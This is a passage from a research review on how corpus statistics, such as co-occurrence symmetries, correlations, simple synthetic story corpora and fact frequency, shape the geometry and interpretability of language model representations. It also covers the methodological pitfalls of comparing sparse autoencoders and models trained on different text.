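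Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, make a more direct connection. They begin with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency of the pair, the relevant quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

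Each entry of the co-occurrence matrix M is positive when two words occur together more often than chance and negative when they occur together less often. Learned embeddings approximate the leading eigenvectors of M. For the months, each entry depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are, so each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting one wave against the other gives a circle.

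The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years and a smooth map for the US states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. In the embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

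The circle does not depend on correlations between months. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M for a pair of months to the value expected by chance, then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words did not help. Deleting the sentences that mention two months would therefore probably have little effect on the circle, because the information is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. However, the researchers edited the matrix for an embedding model and did not retrain a language model on edited text.

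Their proofs also cover only embeddings, which don't change with context. The embedding of "May" is out of place because the word is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the circle. In Gemma, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain how this happens.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted. Embeddings computed from the chorales matched the predicted geometry with an average cosine of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. A transformer trained on chord sequences scored 0.91, but that prediction used similarities between the model's own activations instead of chord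 counts, so it tests only the form of the geometry. Storan and colleagues also reanalysed how seven large language models represent stars and other celestial objects. Five had the pattern expected if co-occurrence depends on distance in the sky. They didn't have the models' training data, so they measured co-occurrence in four astronomy books. Embeddings from these books placed the objects only roughly (an average cosine of 0.55).

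A circle can also arise without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair of numbers at most once. Its number embeddings still formed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. Keeping only the directions that encode those values gave 94 percent accuracy, while removing only those directions gave 3 percent. A circle of months in a language model could therefore reflect the statistics of the corpus, a calculation such as "five months after November", or both. Telling these apart requires intervening on the model's representations as well as plotting them.

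### When a neuron encodes one variable

These results concern directions, while Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, ask when each neuron encodes a single variable. They study a linear autoencoder whose neurons can't have negative activity. Among the networks that reconstruct the variables perfectly, they look for the one that uses the least energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights.

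Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each with a mean of zero. A mixed neuron computes s₁ + s₂ + b, where the bias b has to be large enough to keep the activity from going below zero. Its average squared activity is

var(s₁) + var(s₂) + b²

Two separate neurons, s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂, have a combined average squared activity of

var(s₁) + var(s₂) + b₁² + b₂²

The variances are the same in both cases, so only the biases matter. Each bias must cancel the lowest value its neuron would reach without it. Suppose first that the data fill the square where both variables run from −1 to 1, and then that they fill only the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 inside it.

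| Data | Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Squared bias, mixed neuron | Squared biases, separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −2 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

On the square, both variables can reach their minimum at once, so the mixed neuron needs a large bias, and separate neurons have a smaller total squared bias. On the diamond, one variable must be zero when the other is at its minimum, so the mixed neuron has the smaller squared bias. Recovering both variables requires a second mixed neuron, for s₁ − s₂. Dividing both mixed neurons by √2 keeps the overall scale the same. Their squared biases then total 4 on the square and 1 on the diamond, so separate neurons still have the smaller total on the square, and the mixed pair still has the smaller total on the diamond. This pair is the rotated layout from the first section, with perpendicular directions and two polysemantic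 neurons.

The full theorem covers any finite dataset, provided the network has more neurons than variables. Each variable is measured from its mean, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. A matrix F has the squared minima on its diagonal and the negatives of the covariances elsewhere. The equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 then usually describes an ellipse. In the best network, every neuron encodes a single variable if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data points, the outline a rubber band would make around them.

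In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. Trimming the square's four corners equally makes no difference until the shape becomes a regular octagon, at which point 17 percent of the area is gone. Mixing is more efficient if the corners are trimmed any further.

The variables therefore need not be statistically independent for the network to give them separate neurons. Suppose 49 percent of the data lie at each of the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 1 percent at each of the other two. The correlation between the variables is 0.96, but all four corners are present, so the best network still has separate neurons. This conclusion assumes perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues tried a dataset with 1 percent of its points at one corner of a square and the rest spread equally over the other three. The neurons stayed separate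 under a heavy penalty on errors, but under a lighter one the network made errors at the rare corner and mixed the variables. When some error is allowed, a sufficiently rare combination therefore has much the same effect as a missing one.

Often, one combination of two concepts never occurs in text. For example, anything about a poodle is also about a dog, so "poodle" never occurs without "dog". Separate neurons for the two concepts would both be active on text about poodles. Replacing the "dog" neuron with one for "dog but not poodle" reduces this activity, and the network can still recover "dog" by adding the two neurons' activations. The theorem's condition fails here, so the best network mixes the two concepts at least partly.

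### Removing the corners

In linear networks, the threshold is so sharp that a single data point can determine whether each neuron encodes only one variable. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset whose outline only just enclosed the ellipse, and every neuron in the best network encoded one variable. When they removed one point, some neurons encoded both. Across many generated datasets, the theorem correctly predicted which ones would lead each neuron to encode a single variable, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

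The researchers then trained nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. In one task, a 9-by-9 image has a single lit pixel. A network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons outputs which of nine regions contains the pixel and its position, out of nine, within that region. Penalties on activity and weights represent energy. When all 81 combinations occurred equally often, each neuron encoded either the region or the position. Removing combinations from one corner of the table of outputs made neurons encode both, but removing only one did not. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or repeating them to create a correlation, caused much less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence. Autoencoders for three abstract variables and for images showed the same pattern.

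A simulation with linear recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, distinguishes the effects of correlation and range even more clearly. Each network tracked its own position in a room and its distance from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was always in one of two places. Increasing the share of rooms with fixed rewards strengthened the correlation between position and reward, but the networks kept representing them with separate neurons until every room had fixed rewards.

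Correlated data can also make neurons that each encode one concept look as if they encode several. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An analysis that included only two of the objects classified the third object's neurons as encoding both, because the third object's position partly predicted the other two. The same could happen with language models, since nobody has a complete list of their concepts. A corpus with stronger correlations could make neurons look more polysemantic without changing what they encode.

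Transformers break most of the theorem's assumptions. The residual stream can take negative values and has no privileged basis, so the theorem does not apply to it. Layers with neurons are a closer match, but many current models use activation functions that allow negative values, and standard training penalises large weights without penalising activity. In superposition, a layer also represents more features than it has neurons, the reverse of what the theorem requires. When Dorrell and colleagues removed the theorem's energy penalties and its restriction to nonnegative activity from the pixel task, neurons mixed region and position even though the two were independent. Training a transformer on a corpus that covers every combination of concepts therefore does not guarantee monosemantic neurons.

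### Whether the arrangement repeats

Correlations also affect how similar two networks trained on the same kind of data are. Any comparison of corpora needs this variation between runs as its baseline. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which studies why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a classifier. Their small linear networks receive evidence for several classes, compress it into fewer dimensions and output the class with the most evidence.

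The experiment used three kinds of input. In the first, the pieces of evidence were independent. In the second, evidence for one class always came with evidence for a partner class. In the third, all the classes lay on a ring, and neighbours tended to be active together. For each kind, ten networks were trained from different random starting points, and the cosine between every pair of class directions was computed in each network. The table shows the average correlation between these sets of cosines across networks. A value of 1 would mean that the arrangements are identical apart from rotation or reflection.

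| Input | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlated around a ring | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When inputs are independent, many arrangements of feature directions work equally well, and the starting weights largely determine which one a network learns. Any single network may still be just as easy to interpret, but knowing what its directions represent helps little in interpreting another network. When inputs are correlated across all the classes, far fewer arrangements work well, so most of what is learned about one network's directions also applies to others.

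Interference helps when many features share a few broad patterns, as seasonal words do. In the paired condition, by contrast, partner classes ended up at right angles instead of overlapping, as Elhage and colleagues had found for correlated pairs in the toy model. Prieto and colleagues point out that correlations within pairs leave substantial variance in every principal component, so the data are not close to low-rank. Projecting the data onto fewer dimensions would make the two members of a pair indistinguishable.

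Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers, most of them vision transformers, with a narrow layer before the output. Across four image datasets, the class directions of networks with different starting points had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. But when the researchers took a transformer already trained on about 15 million images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, one of the four datasets, the ten classes were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the earlier arrangements reflected which classes the networks confused, and that this pattern disappeared because the pretrained model made almost no mistakes. A language model can't be that accurate on ordinary text, where several next words are usually possible, so its output directions may keep more of the structure of its corpus.

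## Small, simple corpora and the problem of comparing models trained on different text

Networks that learn from artificial features or lists of words leave out most of what a language model does. A small but otherwise ordinary language model trained on very simple text leaves out less, because it still has to handle grammar and keep track of who did what. Training it many times takes little compute, and it has few enough parts for a person to inspect. If simple text also made those parts easier to understand, that would be fairly direct evidence that the choice of corpus affects interpretability.

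### TinyStories

Eldan and Li, in *TinyStories* (2023), asked how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. Models with around 125 million parameters, trained on general text, rarely stay consistent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that this was partly because the text was so broad, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, each prompt asked for one verb, one noun and one adjective, drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 words, and some prompts also asked for features such as dialogue or a bad ending. Models trained on these stories learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs, even with fewer than 10 million parameters or a single transformer layer. Interpretability researchers now commonly use the corpus, including multilingual versions,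 as a test bed.

Eldan and Li also offered what they called preliminary evidence that these models are easier to interpret. They first looked at a one-layer model with 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. On a passage about two children looking for a banana in a park, several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back. Others attended based on meaning, including one in which "the" and "a" attended to "banana" and another in which most words attended to the children's names.

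To study neurons, they ran 20 stories (about 8,000 tokens) through a model with one million parameters and noted where each neuron was most active. They examined the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer, effectively an arbitrary choice. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence and the other to actions. The first neuron in another layer responded to adjectives, and the neuron with the largest activations of all responded when a story introduced its main character. They then examined two neurons in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found no apparent role for either.

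This comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of size, because GPT2-XL is 1,500 times larger and also learned from a much broader corpus. Eldan and Li mostly credit the smaller model's size. Both models were also given children's stories, which are typical input for only one of them. And looking only at the strongest activations can make a neuron seem easier to interpret than it is, as Elhage and colleagues showed with toy networks. Simple text clearly made it possible to train a coherent model with very few parts, which is useful to interpretability researchers even if each part is no easier to interpret.

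Training on simple text also has a drawback. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) trains its models on TinyStories and warns that such simple text limits the complexity of what they learn. According to the paper, they are likely to learn simple circuits, such as one for working out who receives an object in a sentence, but not highly intricate ones. A researcher might then understand the small model well but learn little about how a large one works.

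### SimpleStories

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, set out to fix two problems with TinyStories. Its stories have no labels and are very repetitive. The exact words "once upon a time" appear in 59 percent of them, and "there was a little" appears in 28 percent.

Their replacement has about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme (such as betrayal), a topic (pirates), a style (noir) and a narrative feature (an unreliable narrator). Half of the stories also have to demonstrate a point of grammar, and a third have to sound like a particular kind of author. The prompt also asks for an opening word with a given part of speech and first letter, so that the stories begin differently. The prompt's settings serve as the story's labels.

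These labels are noisy. When GPT-4o-mini classified 200 of the stories using the full list of options, it recovered the topic 49 percent of the time, the theme 22.5 percent, the narrative feature 15.5 percent and the style 14.5 percent. All four rates are better than chance, which is about 2 percent for the 48 topics. Some topics overlap, such as "outer space" and "space exploration", so perfect scores were unlikely.

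The result is much more varied than TinyStories, with its most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurring in only 7.5 percent of stories. But its average reading level is slightly higher, at US school grade 3.1 against 2.6, and GPT-4o-mini rated the two corpora about equally easy to understand. Comparing models trained on the two therefore mostly tests the effect of variety.

Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters and used linear probes to test whether the models encode the four labels. Each probe uses learned weights to combine the activations for all the tokens in a story, then predicts the label from the result. In all but the smallest model, the probes recovered the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did. However, the probes were trained on about 260,000 labelled stories, while GPT-4o-mini had only the list of options.

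Accuracy was highest at layer 6 of the ten-layer model with 30 million parameters, and the smallest model often reached only half that accuracy. In the larger models, accuracy was about 30 percent lower near the first layers, so the later layers seem to make the labels easier to extract than from the words alone.

Two controls measure how much of the probes' accuracy comes from training. Probes on a 35-million-parameter model with its attention disabled kept 50 to 80 percent of the accuracy, and probes on a copy with random weights kept about 40 percent. Probes can work on a random network because a story about pirates contains the word "pirate", and random weights still pass on some information about which words are present. The remaining 60 percent is good evidence that the trained model learned something about the labels.

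But Finke and colleagues ran these probes only on models trained on SimpleStories, so the results don't show that such models are more interpretable than TinyStories models. The comparison would be easy to make, because the same probes could be run on TinyStories models with the labelled SimpleStories texts as input.

### Reading word pairs from the weights

The direct comparison uses two one-layer models with 8 million parameters, one for each corpus. Both have bilinear layers in place of the usual layers of neurons. A bilinear layer has no activation function. It computes two sets of weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

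y = P[(Ax) ⊙ (Bx)]

A, B and P are tables of weights, and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. This form helps when attention has mixed several tokens into x. If x is the sum of the vectors for "three" and "little", multiplying out the brackets gives a separate term for each pair of tokens: "three" with itself, "little" with itself, and "three" with "little". A researcher can then calculate from the weights alone how strongly the pair "three" and "little" favours "pigs" as the next token. The output of a layer with ReLUs doesn't split into separate terms for each pair, because the effect of one token depends on which neurons the others have switched on.

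Leaving attention out simplifies the calculation further, because the current token can then only pair with itself. If eₐ is the vector for token a and u_c is the vector the model uses to score token c as its next prediction, the layer's contribution is

M(a → c) = u_c · P[(Aeₐ) ⊙ (Beₐ)]

For example, suppose the layer has two units. For the token "once", the first unit's two sums are 3 and 2, and the second unit's are 1 and −1, so their products are 6 and −1. If the units contribute to "upon" with weights 0.5 and 1, the entry for "once → upon" is 3 − 1 = 2. Calculating every entry gives the bigram matrix, a table of how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. No text has to pass through the model, so the choice of evaluation text can't affect the result.

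Most of the matrix's about 10 million entries follow a bell curve, but some are far larger. Finke and colleagues sorted the 10,000 largest outliers by type. In both models, many join pieces of a word that the tokenizer had split, such as "anx" and "iety". The TinyStories model has more outliers that link whole words. Its strongest entry links the marker that opens a story to "once", and "once → upon" ranks 70th. Between 6 and 10 percent of its outliers involve stray characters such as "œ" and "€", which come from encoding errors in the stories. In the SimpleStories model, pairs of whole words are spread more evenly through the outliers.

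Researchers can identify a flaw in the corpus directly from the model's weights, which is probably the most useful result of the comparison. Anyone who studies a TinyStories model will likely spend some time on circuits for stock story openings and encoding errors.

This comparison of weight matrices only weakly supports the abstract's stronger claim that SimpleStories improves interpretability. "Once → upon" is about as easy to interpret as an entry in a weight matrix can be. The strongest entries in the TinyStories model would be no harder to explain than those in the SimpleStories model, many of which reflect the tokenizer more than the stories. The matrix also leaves out attention, so it doesn't show what the models do with words further back. Finke and colleagues concede that there is no good substitute yet for researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with. Their evidence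 supports the narrower conclusion that SimpleStories is a cleaner and more varied corpus for interpretability research.

### Readable models and predictable text

A model trained on a simple corpus may look more interpretable because its internal organisation really is tidier, or because the text contains so little that almost any model of it is easy to describe.

The second effect certainly exists. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tried to reproduce transformers' predictions using rules based only on counts from their training text. Each rule uses counts of what followed similar phrases in the corpus. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses what followed those exact words, another uses what followed "the", any word, and "dog", and a third uses what followed "the dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules. For each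 context, Nguyen picked the rule whose predictions were closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely next token matched the transformer's in 79 percent of cases on TinyStories and 68 percent on Wikipedia.

The model trained on simpler text was therefore easier to describe, but Nguyen did not examine the internals of either model. A network could produce the same predictions with one neuron per rule or with no clear correspondence between neurons and rules. Nguyen also distinguishes describing a prediction from explaining it, because the method selects each rule after the transformer has made its prediction and can't be used to predict which rule will fit. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the TinyStories model was trained on its text four times and the Wikipedia model only once.

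The same ambiguity affects neurons. Suppose researchers used only children's stories to examine the polysemantic neuron from the first section, which responds to English dialogue, Korean text and other unrelated things. They would see it respond only to dialogue and call it monosemantic. The neuron would be the same, but the stories don't contain the other things it responds to. Any score based on how well a description predicts a neuron's activity has this problem and will tend to rise as the evaluation text becomes narrower.

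Testing both models on broad text only partly solves the problem. A model trained only on children's stories was never trained to represent Korean, so its activations on Korean may mean very little. The fairest comparison uses text that both models have learned to handle.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, argue that text that is easy for people to read is not necessarily easy for a small model to learn. Reading grades depend on the length of words and sentences, while Nguyen's rules work better on text with repeated phrases. TinyStories is simple by both measures. SimpleStories has short words but far fewer stock phrases, so a difference between models trained on these two corpora would be weak evidence about the effect of reading level.

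### When the SAE differs and the model doesn't

Many comparisons of models rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which introduce variation of their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the paired directions. An SAE has one set of directions for detecting features and another for reconstructing the activations, so they did the pairing once for each set. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

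By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Unshared features could still be interpretable. One was well described as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

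Overlap depends on the SAE. Smaller SAEs, longer training and the older ReLU design all gave more overlap, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with small ReLU SAEs had reported more than 90 percent. Researchers therefore can't subtract a fixed amount for seed variation from every comparison. But if two models trained on different corpora shared 30 percent of their features, that alone would not be evidence that the corpora had any effect.

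In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. As a group, they lie in a region of activation space that recurs across seeds, but each SAE divides that region into different features. Comparing whole regions may therefore be more reliable than comparing single features, particularly for rare concepts.

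SAEs tend to recover common features, which complicates research on data composition. If a concept becomes more common in a corpus, an SAE may start to find it even though the model represents it just as it did before. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some of them thousands of times more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

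The SAE's own training text can also change the result. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the number of activations used to train an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and compared its features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, 2 percent of the features matched closely, and with 50 million, 29 percent did. Reconstruction error came close to the full-data level with far fewer activations, so a low error doesn't mean the features would stay the same with more data.

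Ghosh and colleagues also compared randomly chosen activations with activations chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. With the same language model, the diverse selection gave features that were easier to describe in 79 percent of matched comparisons. Informal tests on GPT-2 suggest that switching an SAE's training data from web text to children's stories changes its features more than switching its random seed does. Training each model's SAE on that model's own corpus therefore confounds differences between the models with differences between their SAEs.

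### Interpretable features in random networks

An untrained model can produce features that seem interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the input no longer carried consistent information about the words.

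A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find a feature for "serendipitous". The description of that feature is accurate, but the feature comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. A simpler or more repetitive corpus could therefore raise the scores of both trained and random models.

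The problem may be milder in very small models. The gap between trained and random networks was wider at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Interpretability scores might therefore be more informative for models the size of those trained on TinyStories, but researchers would have to check this on each corpus.

Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads across tokens. They use entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and ln 4, about 1.39, for one that responds equally to four. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed lower. High entropy isn't enough, because features whose descriptions predicted their activity no better than chance also had it.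 A feature should respond to varied tokens and still have a description that predicts when it is active.

### Tokenizer, size and loss

Changing the corpus often means changing the tokenizer too. Most SimpleStories models use a custom vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, while the original TinyStories models use GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Finke and colleagues trained the same architecture on SimpleStories with each tokenizer and compared the quality of the generated stories. On a 100-point scale, the custom tokenizer raised coherence by 26.7 points and overall quality by 27.5. They did not make a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so part of their models' advantage over the original TinyStories models could come from the vocabulary.

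The tokenizer also affects what there is to interpret. If "anxiety" is one token, the model needs no link from "anx" to "iety", and the top entries of the bigram matrix would be different. A smaller vocabulary also reduces the total number of parameters. The two SimpleStories models in this test have 35 and 65 million parameters, although their transformer layers have the same design.

Models of the same size can still differ in how well they have learned their training text. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, used a language model to rewrite human-written text with shorter sentences and simpler words while keeping the content about the same. They trained models with 28 to 500 million parameters on each version. Smaller models had worse perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, on both versions.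 The decline was steeper on the original text, with a sharp drop in performance at 28 million parameters. At that size, a difference in interpretability might only mean that one model had learned its corpus less well.

Raw loss can't settle this, since any competent model has a lower loss on simple text. Velasco and Roque instead measured how far each model fell short of the 500-million-parameter model trained on the same version. That is a better basis for matching models, though it assumes the largest model has learned both versions about equally well. The effect of model size on readability is also hard to predict and subtract. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, which is not what the comparison with GPT2-XL would suggest.

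### A fair comparison

Rewriting one corpus, as Velasco and Roque did, is a good starting point because it keeps the subject matter roughly constant. A researcher could mix the same small amount of ordinary text into both versions, so that there is some held-out text both models have learned to handle. The models should share a tokenizer fitted to both versions together, and have the same architecture and number of training tokens.

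The losses will still differ. One solution is to save copies of each model during training and compare the models twice, once after equal training and once at equal loss on the shared text. If the simple-text model is more readable only after equal training, the difference in readability may come from how much the models have learned.

All measurements should then use the shared text. Researchers should train any SAEs on the same mixture of text for both models, and on enough of it for the features to stabilize. Ordinary probes are a necessary cross-check, and probably a better first choice for concepts researchers can label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAE-based probes to five standard methods gave no consistent improvement across 113 classification tasks.

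Each score also needs a baseline from the same network with random weights. Invented figures show why:

| | Simple corpus | Ordinary corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Random weights | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Gain from training | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The model trained on the simple corpus has the higher score, but training contributed more to readability in the other model. Random weights with the same average size as the trained ones are a more demanding baseline than the original starting weights, because Heap and colleagues found that they gave results closer to the trained model's. Another useful baseline keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the other weights, to show how much of the score comes from the vocabulary alone.

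Several models per corpus are needed to measure the variation between training runs, and several SAEs per model to measure the variation that the SAEs add. This takes little compute at this scale. Each SimpleStories model trains in at most 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, so training five models on each of two corpora would take at most 120 GPU-hours, plus the time for the SAEs.

The last requirement is a test of what the features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, provides a template from image models. Li removed a feature found by one SAE, recorded the change δ in the model's output, and then did the same with the matching feature from a second SAE, giving a change δ′. The error is

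ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

Li's analysis also shows that a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. If the cosine between two features' directions is c, the error measured at the layer itself is at least 1 − c², however well their activity agrees. At c = 0.7 that minimum is 0.51, about twice the permitted error of 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared might therefore fail a test of this kind.

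Li compares two SAEs on the same model, so their outputs are directly comparable. Separately trained language models have different internal coordinates, but two that share a tokenizer give probabilities for the same next tokens. A researcher could remove the feature for dialogue from each model and check, on the same passages, whether quotation marks and words such as "said" become less likely while other predictions stay the same. A more specific effect in one model would be much stronger evidence of its greater interpretability than better descriptions of its features would be.

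## How often a concept appears in the corpus

Researchers can begin studying the effect of frequency within a single model, which takes fewer controls than comparing models trained on different text. A large corpus mentions some facts millions of times and others a few dozen times, but the architecture, tokenizer and training run are the same for all of them. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study whether models represent common facts more simply than rare ones.

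### Facts as linear maps

A fact here has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the" and "trumpet". Let s be the activation vector for the subject at a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. For a given prompt, the many nonlinear layers between them compute a complicated function F that turns s into o.

A linear relational embedding replaces that function with one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation:

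F(s) ≈ Ws + b

Mathematicians call a map of this form affine. If the approximation is good, the same W and b map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar, and a person can describe how the model handles the relation without following every layer.

To find W, researchers use the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues calculated it for eight examples of each relation and averaged the results. The vector b is the average of F(s) − Js over the same examples, where J is each example's own Jacobian.

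For an example with single numbers, suppose F(1) = 3.1 with a slope of 2.1, and F(3) = 6.9 with a slope of 1.9. W is the average slope, 2.0. Subtracting each slope times its input from the output leaves 1.0 and 1.2, which average to b = 1.1. The approximation therefore gives F(2) = 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = 5.1. If the network's actual output is near 5.1, the function is close to a straight line in this range.

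Hernandez and colleagues, who developed this method for language models, proposed two scores for it. Faithfulness is how often the approximation predicts the same object as the model. Causality is how often an edit based on W changes the model's answer as intended. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, a researcher takes the final vector o′ from a guitarist's prompt and works backwards through W to find the necessary change in the subject:

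Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which approximates an inverse when a matrix can't be inverted exactly. The researcher adds Δs to the Miles Davis vector and lets the model continue. Merullo and colleagues mainly used the causality score, partly because a half-trained model that gives the same answer to everything can score well on faithfulness. Causality is also stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it tests whether the model uses the direction.

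### The frequency threshold

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations covering 10,488 subjects and objects. They excluded one, which matches landmarks to continents, because 74 percent of its answers were Antarctica. For the other 24, they counted how often each subject occurred in the same training sequence as its object.

They could get precise counts for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models whose training batches anyone can reconstruct. They searched about 2 trillion tokens and measured causality in eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, at points from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they had only the finished model and slightly high counts based on whole documents.

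The correlation between the average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and objects and the relation's causality score was 0.82. It was 0.66 when counting only the subjects and 0.59 when counting only the objects, so it seems to matter that the two appear together. Merullo and colleagues treat a relation with a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. The table shows the average co-occurrence count above which relations reached that level on average.

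| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The smaller model needed more exposure, although three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

The threshold hardly depended on the stage of training. Relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens were already very likely to have high causality scores. A thousand co-occurrences is one per 41 million tokens at that stage, but one per 2 billion after 2 trillion tokens. This suggests that the total number of exposures matters more than a fact's share of the corpus. If so, training longer on the same mixture would make more relations linear.

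Some relations don't fit the pattern. OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time when the prompt includes five examples, but the causality score is only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average. The relation between products and the companies that make them is also rare and shows a similar gap. In both cases the model seems to retrieve the facts without using one consistent linear map. Causality can also exceed accuracy during training. At one checkpoint, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65 percent and an accuracy of only 42 percent. By the end of training, the two measures differed by 11 percentage points or less on average. Some relations below the threshold also became linear.

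Merullo and colleagues also tried to do the reverse and predict frequency from a model's internals. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on measurements from OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. It estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten in 65 percent of cases. This fell to 42 percent when the random forest used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. Always guessing the average frequency achieved 31 percent.

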